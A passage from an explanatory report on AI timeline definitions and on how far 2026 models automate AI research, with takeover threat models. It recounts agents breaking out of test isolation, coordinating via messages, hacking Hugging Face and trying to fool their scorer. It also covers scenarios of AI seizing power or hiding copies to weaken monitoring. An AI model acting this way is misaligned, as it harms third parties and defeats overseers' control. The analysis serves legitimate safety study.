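| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI. But they kept computing power constant, and its growth would speed up progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

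They used a rough estimate by Greenblatt to convert years of progress into abilities. Six years of recent progress corresponds to about a millionfold increase in effective computation. After that much progress, a company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as capable as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end up with 30 million. Each would think 120 times as fast as a person, and its lead over the best human expert would be about three times that expert's lead over a typical one.

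Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In the version that Davidson and Houlden summarise, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligent AI research in eight months, and to superintelligence in every cognitive field five months later. Davidson and Houlden equate this with about ten years of progress in 13 months, and give roughly a 20 percent chance that events would move faster.

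| Forecaster | Starting point | End point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, as summarised by Davidson and Houlden | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence in every cognitive field | 13 months |
| Cotra, to 80,000 Hours | Full or nearly full automation of AI research | Superintelligence that people cannot control | About 12 months by default |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research, if before 2035 | AI that outperforms top experts at all remote work | Median of about 1.75 years |
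| Metaculus, October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | Superintelligence | Median of 28.1 months |

The estimates differ partly because they start from different points. Metaculus starts counting from AI that may be unable to automate research, so its interval includes any time needed to reach that ability. Greenblatt's interval begins at parity, before full automation, and ends well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. His estimate is therefore slower than Cotra's by more than the nine months between their figures.

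Cotra's default one-year scenario assumes that companies put nearly all of their AI labour into making better AI. She also mentioned 6 and 18 months as possibilities, and hoped that developers would slow down and use the time for protective work. Davidson and Houlden's reading of *AI 2027* implies that when AI automates research, superintelligence is still about ten years away at the recent rate of progress. If so, Cotra's default is close to the fast end of their range. If the first year instead brought three years of progress, a little below their median result, AI would be far more capable than the best human researchers in some fields but probably not yet superintelligent in all of them.

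## Have the AI systems of 2026 reached any of these thresholds?

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published measurements of how much of their research AI does. AI was clearly speeding up the work, but people still directed it. Cotra's lower threshold requires AI to automate most AI research and, as a result, to make AI progress many times faster. A company could be close to meeting one of these requirements and far from meeting the other.

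### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels:

- At AL3, AI collaborates. It does large portions of a task under close human direction.
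- At AL4, AI leads. It completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works alone. It identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it.

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

"Leads" therefore means less than it would if Anthropic were describing a person. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down, then checks its diagnosis and approves the repair, Claude counts as having led the task, even though the researcher noticed the problem and decided it was worth solving.

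According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, including 378 in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

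Anthropic used its own model to rate how much that model contributes. At least 64 percent of the work was at AL3, so rating borderline tasks even slightly too high could have inflated the 26 percent considerably. Such an error is less likely to explain the rise since February, provided the model applied the same standard in both months.

Whether this counts as AI research automation, in which AI does most of the research and engineering, depends on how much human direction the definition allows. AI led only about a quarter of the work, but it did large portions of nearly all of it. Anthropic more clearly falls short of stricter definitions, such as Greenblatt's parity, because with no work at AL5, a company that dismissed its researchers would have nobody to choose or supervise the tasks. Full recursive self-improvement is even further away, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,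 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent it.

### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI. Anthropic reports on this threshold in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold and was "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

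The September card for Opus 5.5 again found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI, but the estimates were rising. That card put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7.

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its November assessment, METR estimated that their scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate is slightly higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

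To pass the twofold test, AI alone must double the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of 1.7 from METR's figures, which falls short. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at METR's figure of 80 percent, overall progress must reach 2.25 times its old pace to pass the test. However, METR's range for the overall figure is wide and implies that AI's contribution is a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6.

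Cotra, who works at METR, disagreed. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appears to have been crossed already. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stands relative to its policy.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reasons why the estimate may be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder kinds of work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause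 the acceleration. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions, which METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

All of these estimates are well below Cotra's lower threshold. In her example, a tenfold speed-up reduced ten years of work to one. A 1.7-fold speed-up would reduce it to almost six years, and a 2.6-fold speed-up to almost four.

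Later models may be no easier to judge. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models for METR and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI set itself an easier target, an "automated research intern", and announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had met it. By this it means AI that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

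OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from researchers' sessions whether its agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) had succeeded at each task. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

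That is consistent with the claim, since an intern works under direction, but it shows how far the claim is from research automation. A task of four to eight hours takes at most one working day, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers used them mostly for code, and increasingly for technical help and for monitoring experiments, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

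OpenAI also calculated that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total.

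### Why much more code need not mean much faster progress

Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. Engineers there commit code about five times as often as they did six months earlier, according to a study of the company's workforce described in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. If progress rose in proportion to code, Anthropic would be progressing about five times as fast, but METR's estimate of the speedup is less than half of that.

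The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule behind the fourfold limit in the previous section.

Human attention is scarce in other parts of the work too. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which covers the same workforce study, reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. One engineer told the researchers about "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

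The amount of code is also a poor measure of its value. When code takes almost no effort to write, engineers build tools and tests that they would not have bothered with before. Some of these are useful, but probably less useful than the code the engineers would have written anyway.

Counts of experiments are hard to interpret too. At OpenAI, each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' effort and to slow the rest of the work.

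Researchers' own impressions are no more reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

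Even if the employees were right, their answers could be consistent with METR's estimate under Amdahl's law. If AI makes part of the research process 12 times as fast, but the rest is unchanged and took up about 55 percent of the original time, the whole process becomes only 1.7 times as fast. Waiting for experiments, deciding what to try and reviewing results could plausibly take up that share of the time.

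### Is any model of 2026 artificial general intelligence?

In the strict sense, AGI can do any intellectual task a person can, so one important exception, such as research, is enough to rule it out. According to McCandlish's summary, METR examined Anthropic's newest unreleased models and concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That finding covers only one company, but OpenAI has announced only an AI research intern and doesn't expect to have an AI researcher until 2028.

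OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, which rules out agents that need help with most of their longer successful tasks. Much of the valuable work the charter refers to is also physical. If AI cannot do AI research unaided, it also fails the definitions of HLMI, TED-AI and superintelligence, all of which include that work. Only the mild sense of AGI, which has no agreed test that current models could fail, remains in dispute. Max Hodak used that sense in November when he said that existing models already count.

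### Firms, jobs and economic growth

Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages concerns what AI can do, so slow adoption cannot show that AI has failed to meet it. Adoption is still worth looking at because it shows what companies find AI useful for.

For a study published in November, Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds (summarised in HeadTopics, *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, 2026). Between them, the customers used AI in every field of knowledge work, and they valued it more often for getting through more work or improving their service than for cutting costs. Employees had lost jobs to automation at only two of the companies. About two thirds had cut hiring because of AI, though ten had hired more people because of it. These companies chose to buy Claude and agreed to talk about it, so they are not typical.

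At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires after early 2025. According to NDTV, about one in three of the company's machine-learning managers and one in five of its software managers said in April that AI had led them to hire less.

Anthropic's own hiring is the best evidence about Karnofsky's condition. An AI company has the newest models, the people who built them and a strong reason to use them, whereas most firms may be slow to adopt AI because they lack expertise or have to reorganise. Software is also the occupation in which AI is most capable. If AI could do this work unaided at the cost of a human worker, Anthropic would have little need for more engineers. Instead, the company tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring grew. Rapid business growth could explain some of the hiring, but the system card's judgement that Opus 5 was not close to replacing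 research staff supports the same conclusion.

Cost is a further obstacle. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, now uses more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. At these prices, AI that still needs a researcher working with it is not obviously cheap, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower and the agents may produce more than one person could.

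The growth condition is the easiest to check. Cotra's transition requires the world economy to grow by about 32 percent a year. At that rate, an economy would be 2.3 times as large after three years. The richest economies grow by about 2 percent a year, and executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over three years.

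Evidence of this kind says little about Muehlhauser's version of TAI, in which the transition is already certain but not yet visible.

### The verdicts

Much of the evidence about AI research comes from the companies themselves, and METR's independent assessment relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

| Definition | Evidence in 2026 | Self-reported? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Agents complete well-defined tasks, with human help in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks | Yes | Met, by OpenAI's account |
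| AI research automation: AI does most of the research and engineering | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's work and at least collaborates on over 90% | Yes, and rated by Claude | Disputed |
| Dramatic acceleration (Anthropic): AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace | Anthropic's estimates of 1.5 to 1.7; about 1.7 from METR's figures; Cotra thinks it is crossed | Partly | Disputed |
| Lower threshold (Cotra, 2022): most AI research automated and progress many times faster | Progress at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast as before | Partly | Not met |
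| Parity in AI research (Greenblatt) | No work at Anthropic done without people | Yes | Not met |
| Full recursive self-improvement (Amodei) | No work at Anthropic done without people | Yes | Not met |
| AGI, mild sense | Hodak's opinion that existing models already count | – | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| AGI, strict sense | AI cannot make the most important contributions to model training alone | Partly | Not met |
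| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Agents need steering on longer tasks; much valuable work is physical | Partly | Not met |
| HLMI, TED-AI and superintelligence | AI cannot yet do AI research unaided | Partly | Not met |
| TAI, jobs and wages (Karnofsky) | Anthropic's technical hiring still growing; Opus 5 not close to replacing research staff | Yes | Not met, on indirect evidence |
| TAI as locked-in impact (Muehlhauser) | None that could decide it | – | Cannot be measured |
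| TAI as growth (Cotra, to Filan) | Growth of about 2% a year in the richest economies, against 32% required | No | Not met |

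## Does serious risk begin before the economy is transformed?

In 2026 the world economy was growing at nothing like the rate in Cotra's definition of TAI. Yet in July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers without anyone at OpenAI noticing, and in September the company gave one of its models the highest risk rating in its safety rules. A single date for TAI can blur four different events:

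- An AI system becomes able to cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or through its own unauthorised actions.
- People lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo calls this the point of no return.
- AI systems take over most AI research.
- Economic growth accelerates.

These events could happen in several orders. A model might help terrorists make a pathogen before it could do a researcher's job, and growth might accelerate while people remained in control. Some are also much easier to observe than others. Statistical offices measure growth, and a company can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but people may not recognise a point of no return until years later.

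The point of no return resembles Muehlhauser's idea of a locked-in impact, but the two can occur at different times. A transition as large as the industrial revolution might already be certain while people can still influence how safely it goes.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, and that it could easily come years before growth accelerates. It might be the day a dangerous system finishes training or goes into use, or it might come years earlier if less advanced AI had already done enough damage. He expected influence to decline over an extended period rather than in a single day.

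He was responding partly to people who inferred from ordinary growth figures that TAI must be at least five years away. They reasoned that a technology about to transform the economy should already be adding something to growth. Kokotajlo replied that growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI's abilities, but possibly of different abilities and after different delays:

date growth accelerates = arrival of the economic abilities + time they take to spread

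point of no return = arrival of the dangerous abilities + time they take to have their effect

Suppose that AI capable of raising world growth arrives in 2030 and takes eight years to spread, while AI capable of ending human control arrives in 2033 and takes one year to do so. Growth then accelerates in 2038, four years after the point of no return in 2034, even though the economic abilities came first. The two dates will be close only if the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar. Kokotajlo thought that anyone who expects this has to argue for it. He thought it entirely possible that growth would accelerate at the same time as the point of no return or years earlier, and he did not claim that the point of no return will come first.

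### How could people lose control before growth accelerates?

Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios involve AI that takes power by political or military means. He gave three reasons why this might be easier than transforming the economy. Political and military skills might be easier to develop than the skills needed to speed up the whole economy. One very capable system that costs a million dollars a day could secretly direct a political faction, whereas AI has to be cheaper than people before it can replace them in most jobs. A takeover might also be quicker than building factories and displacing established firms. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, though Kokotajlo acknowledged that many wars last longer.

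The cost argument is the most convincing of these because it relies only on the fact that new abilities usually appear first in expensive systems. Nobody has good evidence about whether political skill is easier for AI than economic skill.

In another scenario, AI only has to neutralise its opponents, because delay then works in its favour. Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts, and thought AI could defeat them by agreeing with the important people who already called them paranoid. But by late 2026 the critics included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies, so discrediting them all would be much harder. AI could still persuade a single company that a faulty safety method had worked.

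People could also cause the point of no return. A company or government that dismissed the risk might use AI to win the argument, or AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that nobody could agree on safety measures. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves, so economic growth would stay ordinary while the technology advanced. OpenAI already restricts access to one of its models, though on a smaller scale and for a different reason. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The strongest abilities of an AI company's models therefore need not reach the wider economy.

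Kokotajlo's comparison between destruction and growth relies on the fewest assumptions about AI. He wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth. If AI gives more people the means of destruction, someone may use them long before the economy is transformed.

He also considered what would happen if all the important skills arrived together. AI would go quickly from doing everything badly to doing everything well, and growth would accelerate shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning. If the skills arrived separately, the economic ones could come before or after the dangerous ones. AI in 2026 fits the second case better, since it is very good at hacking and programming but cannot yet do AI research unaided.

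Kokotajlo argued that having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. How much more likely depends on how independent they are. If five independent scenarios each have a 10 percent chance, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will happen. If all five require the same thing, such as AI that can deceive its developers for months, the chance could be as low as 10 percent. Several of his scenarios share such assumptions, so the length of the list is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

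Kokotajlo used European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up substantially until around 1850. He thought non-Europeans had already lost most of their chance to change the outcome. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that the world was already changing quickly by 1700. By the reader's figures, population grew by 0.18 percent a year in the period up to 1700, twice as fast as before, and by 0.41 percent a year over the next 120 years. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries are a better guide than the whole world but thought most of his points still held. The example shows that conquest can come before a large acceleration, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, and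 he warned readers not to rely heavily on such analogies.

A more general objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so economic growth should accelerate somewhat first. Kokotajlo replied with a rough model in which growth accelerates only after AI automates an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent. By then, he thought, AI might well be able to do the tasks that at least one of his scenarios requires. The 30 percent is a guess, and his reply holds only if those tasks are among the easier ones to automate. He conceded that the stock-market value of leading AI projects would be a much better indicator than world output, because investors can react before the technology spreads.

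### Is there really a point of no return?

In her 2022 update, Cotra was not sure what "point of no return" refers to. She thought changing course becomes harder over time, and that some very late measures, such as shutting down all the data centres, could still help. She also pointed out that it is easy to place a point of no return in the past, since someone could argue that alignment is so difficult that it was already too late when humanity failed to start work on it 20 years earlier.

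Kokotajlo had recognised part of this problem in an earlier post, *The date of AI Takeover*, where he wrote that a gradual loss of control might have begun years before. He and Cotra therefore agree that influence can decline gradually, but they differ over whether one date usefully summarises the decline.

Someone who believes in a sharp point of no return may abandon a project that would finish a month after it, but on Cotra's view the project could still have some value. One reader of her update suggested that the first hugely popular AI product would mark the point of no return, by showing that the market favors capability over safety. Cotra disagreed, because people could still do many things afterwards, including alignment research.

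But a late measure can be physically possible and still very unlikely. A government could order a few companies to switch off their data centres today. Once hospitals, banks and armies depended on the same computers, the order would cause great harm, and copies of a model running elsewhere could make it ineffective. Planners can avoid the dispute about a single date by asking how long each measure will remain practical. International treaties take years to negotiate, so they will probably stop being useful well before an emergency shutdown does.

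### A risk threshold without economics

Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra used in her forecast, also wrote a report for Open Philanthropy in 2021 about AI that might seek power. He concentrated on systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that give considerable power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, and persuasion.
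- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world represents, reasonably accurately, what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

A program that predicts protein shapes may be better than any scientist at that task, but it doesn't plan. A chess program plans, but it models only the chessboard. A system could meet all three conditions on the day it finishes training, before anyone has made money from it. Thousands of narrow programs for driving, accounting and farming, on the other hand, might raise growth considerably even if none of them met all three.

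Carlsmith's conditions describe what makes an AI system capable of seeking power effectively. Whether it would seek power depends on its goals, and whether it would succeed depends on people's defences. The conditions leave out some dangers from misuse, since someone could still learn how to make a weapon from a model with no plans of its own.

### How AI companies use such thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks cover both misuse and unauthorised action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It focuses on "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. None of the thresholds requires faster economic growth.

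OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it introduces an unprecedented kind of danger. Safeguards are then required during development too, because the model could cause harm before its release.

For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working ways to exploit them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was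 the first model to reach it. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and taken full control of a well-protected operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

The rating measures only Astra's capabilities. OpenAI also tested how models behave, by checking whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when they faced its hardest hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold, and be more dangerous, while behaving better than a less capable model. OpenAI still has to guard against misuse and the possibility that Astra behaves worse outside the tests.

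The framework also has a Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. That fivefold speed-up lies between Anthropic's twofold threshold and the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's example. OpenAI included it because its oversight methods might not keep up, which is a reason to care about AI research automation even if it never affects the economy.

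A company that sets its own thresholds can revise them. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, then judged its new safeguards sufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework as Astra approached the Critical level, and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs.

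OpenAI later proposed common standards under which companies would have to prove that they had enough safeguards before a model passed a set level of ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to base these levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's own figures. Risk thresholds avoid the long delay of economic statistics but are much harder to verify.

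### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they exploited flaws in shared software to get online and leave one another messages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this.

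Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents coordinated the attack through a shared message board. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), about 1,200 agents were on the board and 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the 700 were trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI found that the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

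The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity later that month. The company did not begin to stop the agents until 19 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

The incident is direct evidence that AI agents can cause unauthorised harm before any economic transformation. The main model had no customers, so it could not have affected the economy through ordinary use. However, the damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the incident was far from a permanent loss of control. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. The agents were working to pass a test and did not try very hard to hide from people. OpenAI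 stopped them once it understood what they were doing.

Commentators disagree about how much weight to give the circumstances. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several reasons for calm, including the reduced safeguards, a possibly botched test environment and the long history of AI systems cheating on tests. It concludes that treating the event as anything other than misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that the AI's actions would have been a serious felony if a person had committed them. OpenAI lost control of what the agents did for a time, but it could still shut them down and later regained control.

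Cotra was more alarmed than most. Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, she felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her "50%" compares the scale, cooperation and deceptiveness of two sets of incidents and is not a probability. Nobody knows whether the remaining steps are as easy as the ones the agents took. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its research. One reader understood her six-month forecast to cover only the hidden group, not the takeover.

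The incident also matters for the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from limited influence to overwhelming power. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff roughly as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo preferred to ask what the period before the point of no return would be like: whether smaller failures give warning, whether people worry about the risk, how varied the AI systems are, how many projects are near the front, and how strange and fast-moving the world has become. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident and Astra's abilities had made its work on safeguards more urgent. This is some evidence of a slow takeoff on Kokotajlo's definition, although growth figures show no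 sign of one.

### One forecast, six years or fifteen

The following timeline is invented, but it shows how much the choice of threshold can matter to a planner. In January 2027 a foundation that funds alignment research accepts this forecast:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2030 | An AI system can cause a catastrophe |
| 2031 | AI systems do most AI research |
| 2033 | People lose most of their ability to correct course |
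| 2042 | The world economy begins to double every 2.5 years |

The foundation has fifteen years if it plans for the growth threshold and six if it plans for the point of no return. A programme that spent four years training new researchers and five years on their first large project would produce results in 2036, six years before the growth threshold but three years after the point of no return. If the foundation spread a budget of $150 million evenly over fifteen years, it would have $90 million left in 2033.

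The forecast matters even if the foundation is not certain of it. If the foundation thought there was a 40 percent chance that control would be lost by 2033, the nine-year programme would have at most a 60 percent chance of finishing in time. The foundation might still pay for the programme, but it would also want quicker projects.

### Would slow deployment delay the risk as well?

Taking control of a country requires more than hacking skill. Armies, courts and power companies may adopt AI as slowly as other organisations do, so the delays that hold back growth could also postpone the point at which AI has so much authority that people can't remove it from power. Cotra's own account of a takeover depends partly on adoption. The takeover begins inside an AI company, but by the end governments and militaries may fully depend on the compromised systems. If they adopted those systems slowly,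 people would have longer to discover the problem.

AI also depends on human labour. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss "self-sufficient AI", which would run its own mines, factories and robots without human labour. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. If Lee is right, AI that got rid of people would soon run out of electricity and working chips. The machinery needed for self-sufficiency would also take years to build and would probably raise growth before it made people unnecessary.

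This is a good argument against a sudden takeover that leaves no role for people. It is weaker against an earlier loss of influence, because people could go on running power stations long after they had lost the ability to change what the AI was doing. It also doesn't cover AI that a company runs internally, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Regulation could also keep economic growth low without making AI less capable. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the possibility that governments block AI's innovations in housing and medicine while AI tools become very strong.

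How much time slow adoption provides also depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the interval between AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90 percent of fields. It gives a 25 percent chance that the interval will be under one year and a 50 percent chance that it will be under four. This median is shorter than the blog's median for how long human-level AI will take to spread, so in its forecast superhuman AI arrives before most of the economy has finished adopting human-level AI.

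## What is the case for doing alignment research with AI systems just before superintelligence?

At the end of her 2022 update, Cotra suggested that limited, uncreative AI systems working on short tasks might allow extremely fast progress in alignment research during the last few months or year before other systems could take over the world. She was unsure how realistic this was and wanted to think it through further. The idea follows naturally from her lower threshold, because if fairly simple systems can speed up the research that makes AI more capable, similar systems might also speed up the research that makes it safe.

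The period just before superintelligence is often called crunch time. It begins when AI has automated a substantial part of AI research and ends when AI becomes too powerful to control. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks it is close. He told WIRED there is a consensus that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity" (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, 2026).

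### How the idea became a company plan

OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use many copies of it to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise. The company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its total budget never came close to 20 percent. In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. This wording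 is much easier to satisfy, because a company could meet it with content filters and security work without automating any alignment research.

Joe Carlsmith developed the idea more fully in 2025 under the name "AI for AI safety". His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops: a capabilities loop, in which better AI helps make AI more capable, and a safety loop, in which better AI helps people handle more capable AI safely. He is most frightened by scenarios in which the capabilities loop speeds up while safety still depends on a few slow human researchers.

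Carlsmith's main goal is an "alignment MVP", or minimum viable product, a term he took from Jan Leike, who later helped to lead the Superalignment team. It means AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that this is a better goal than aligning superintelligence directly:

1. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence.
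2. If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could therefore build an alignment MVP too, and finish the job with its help.
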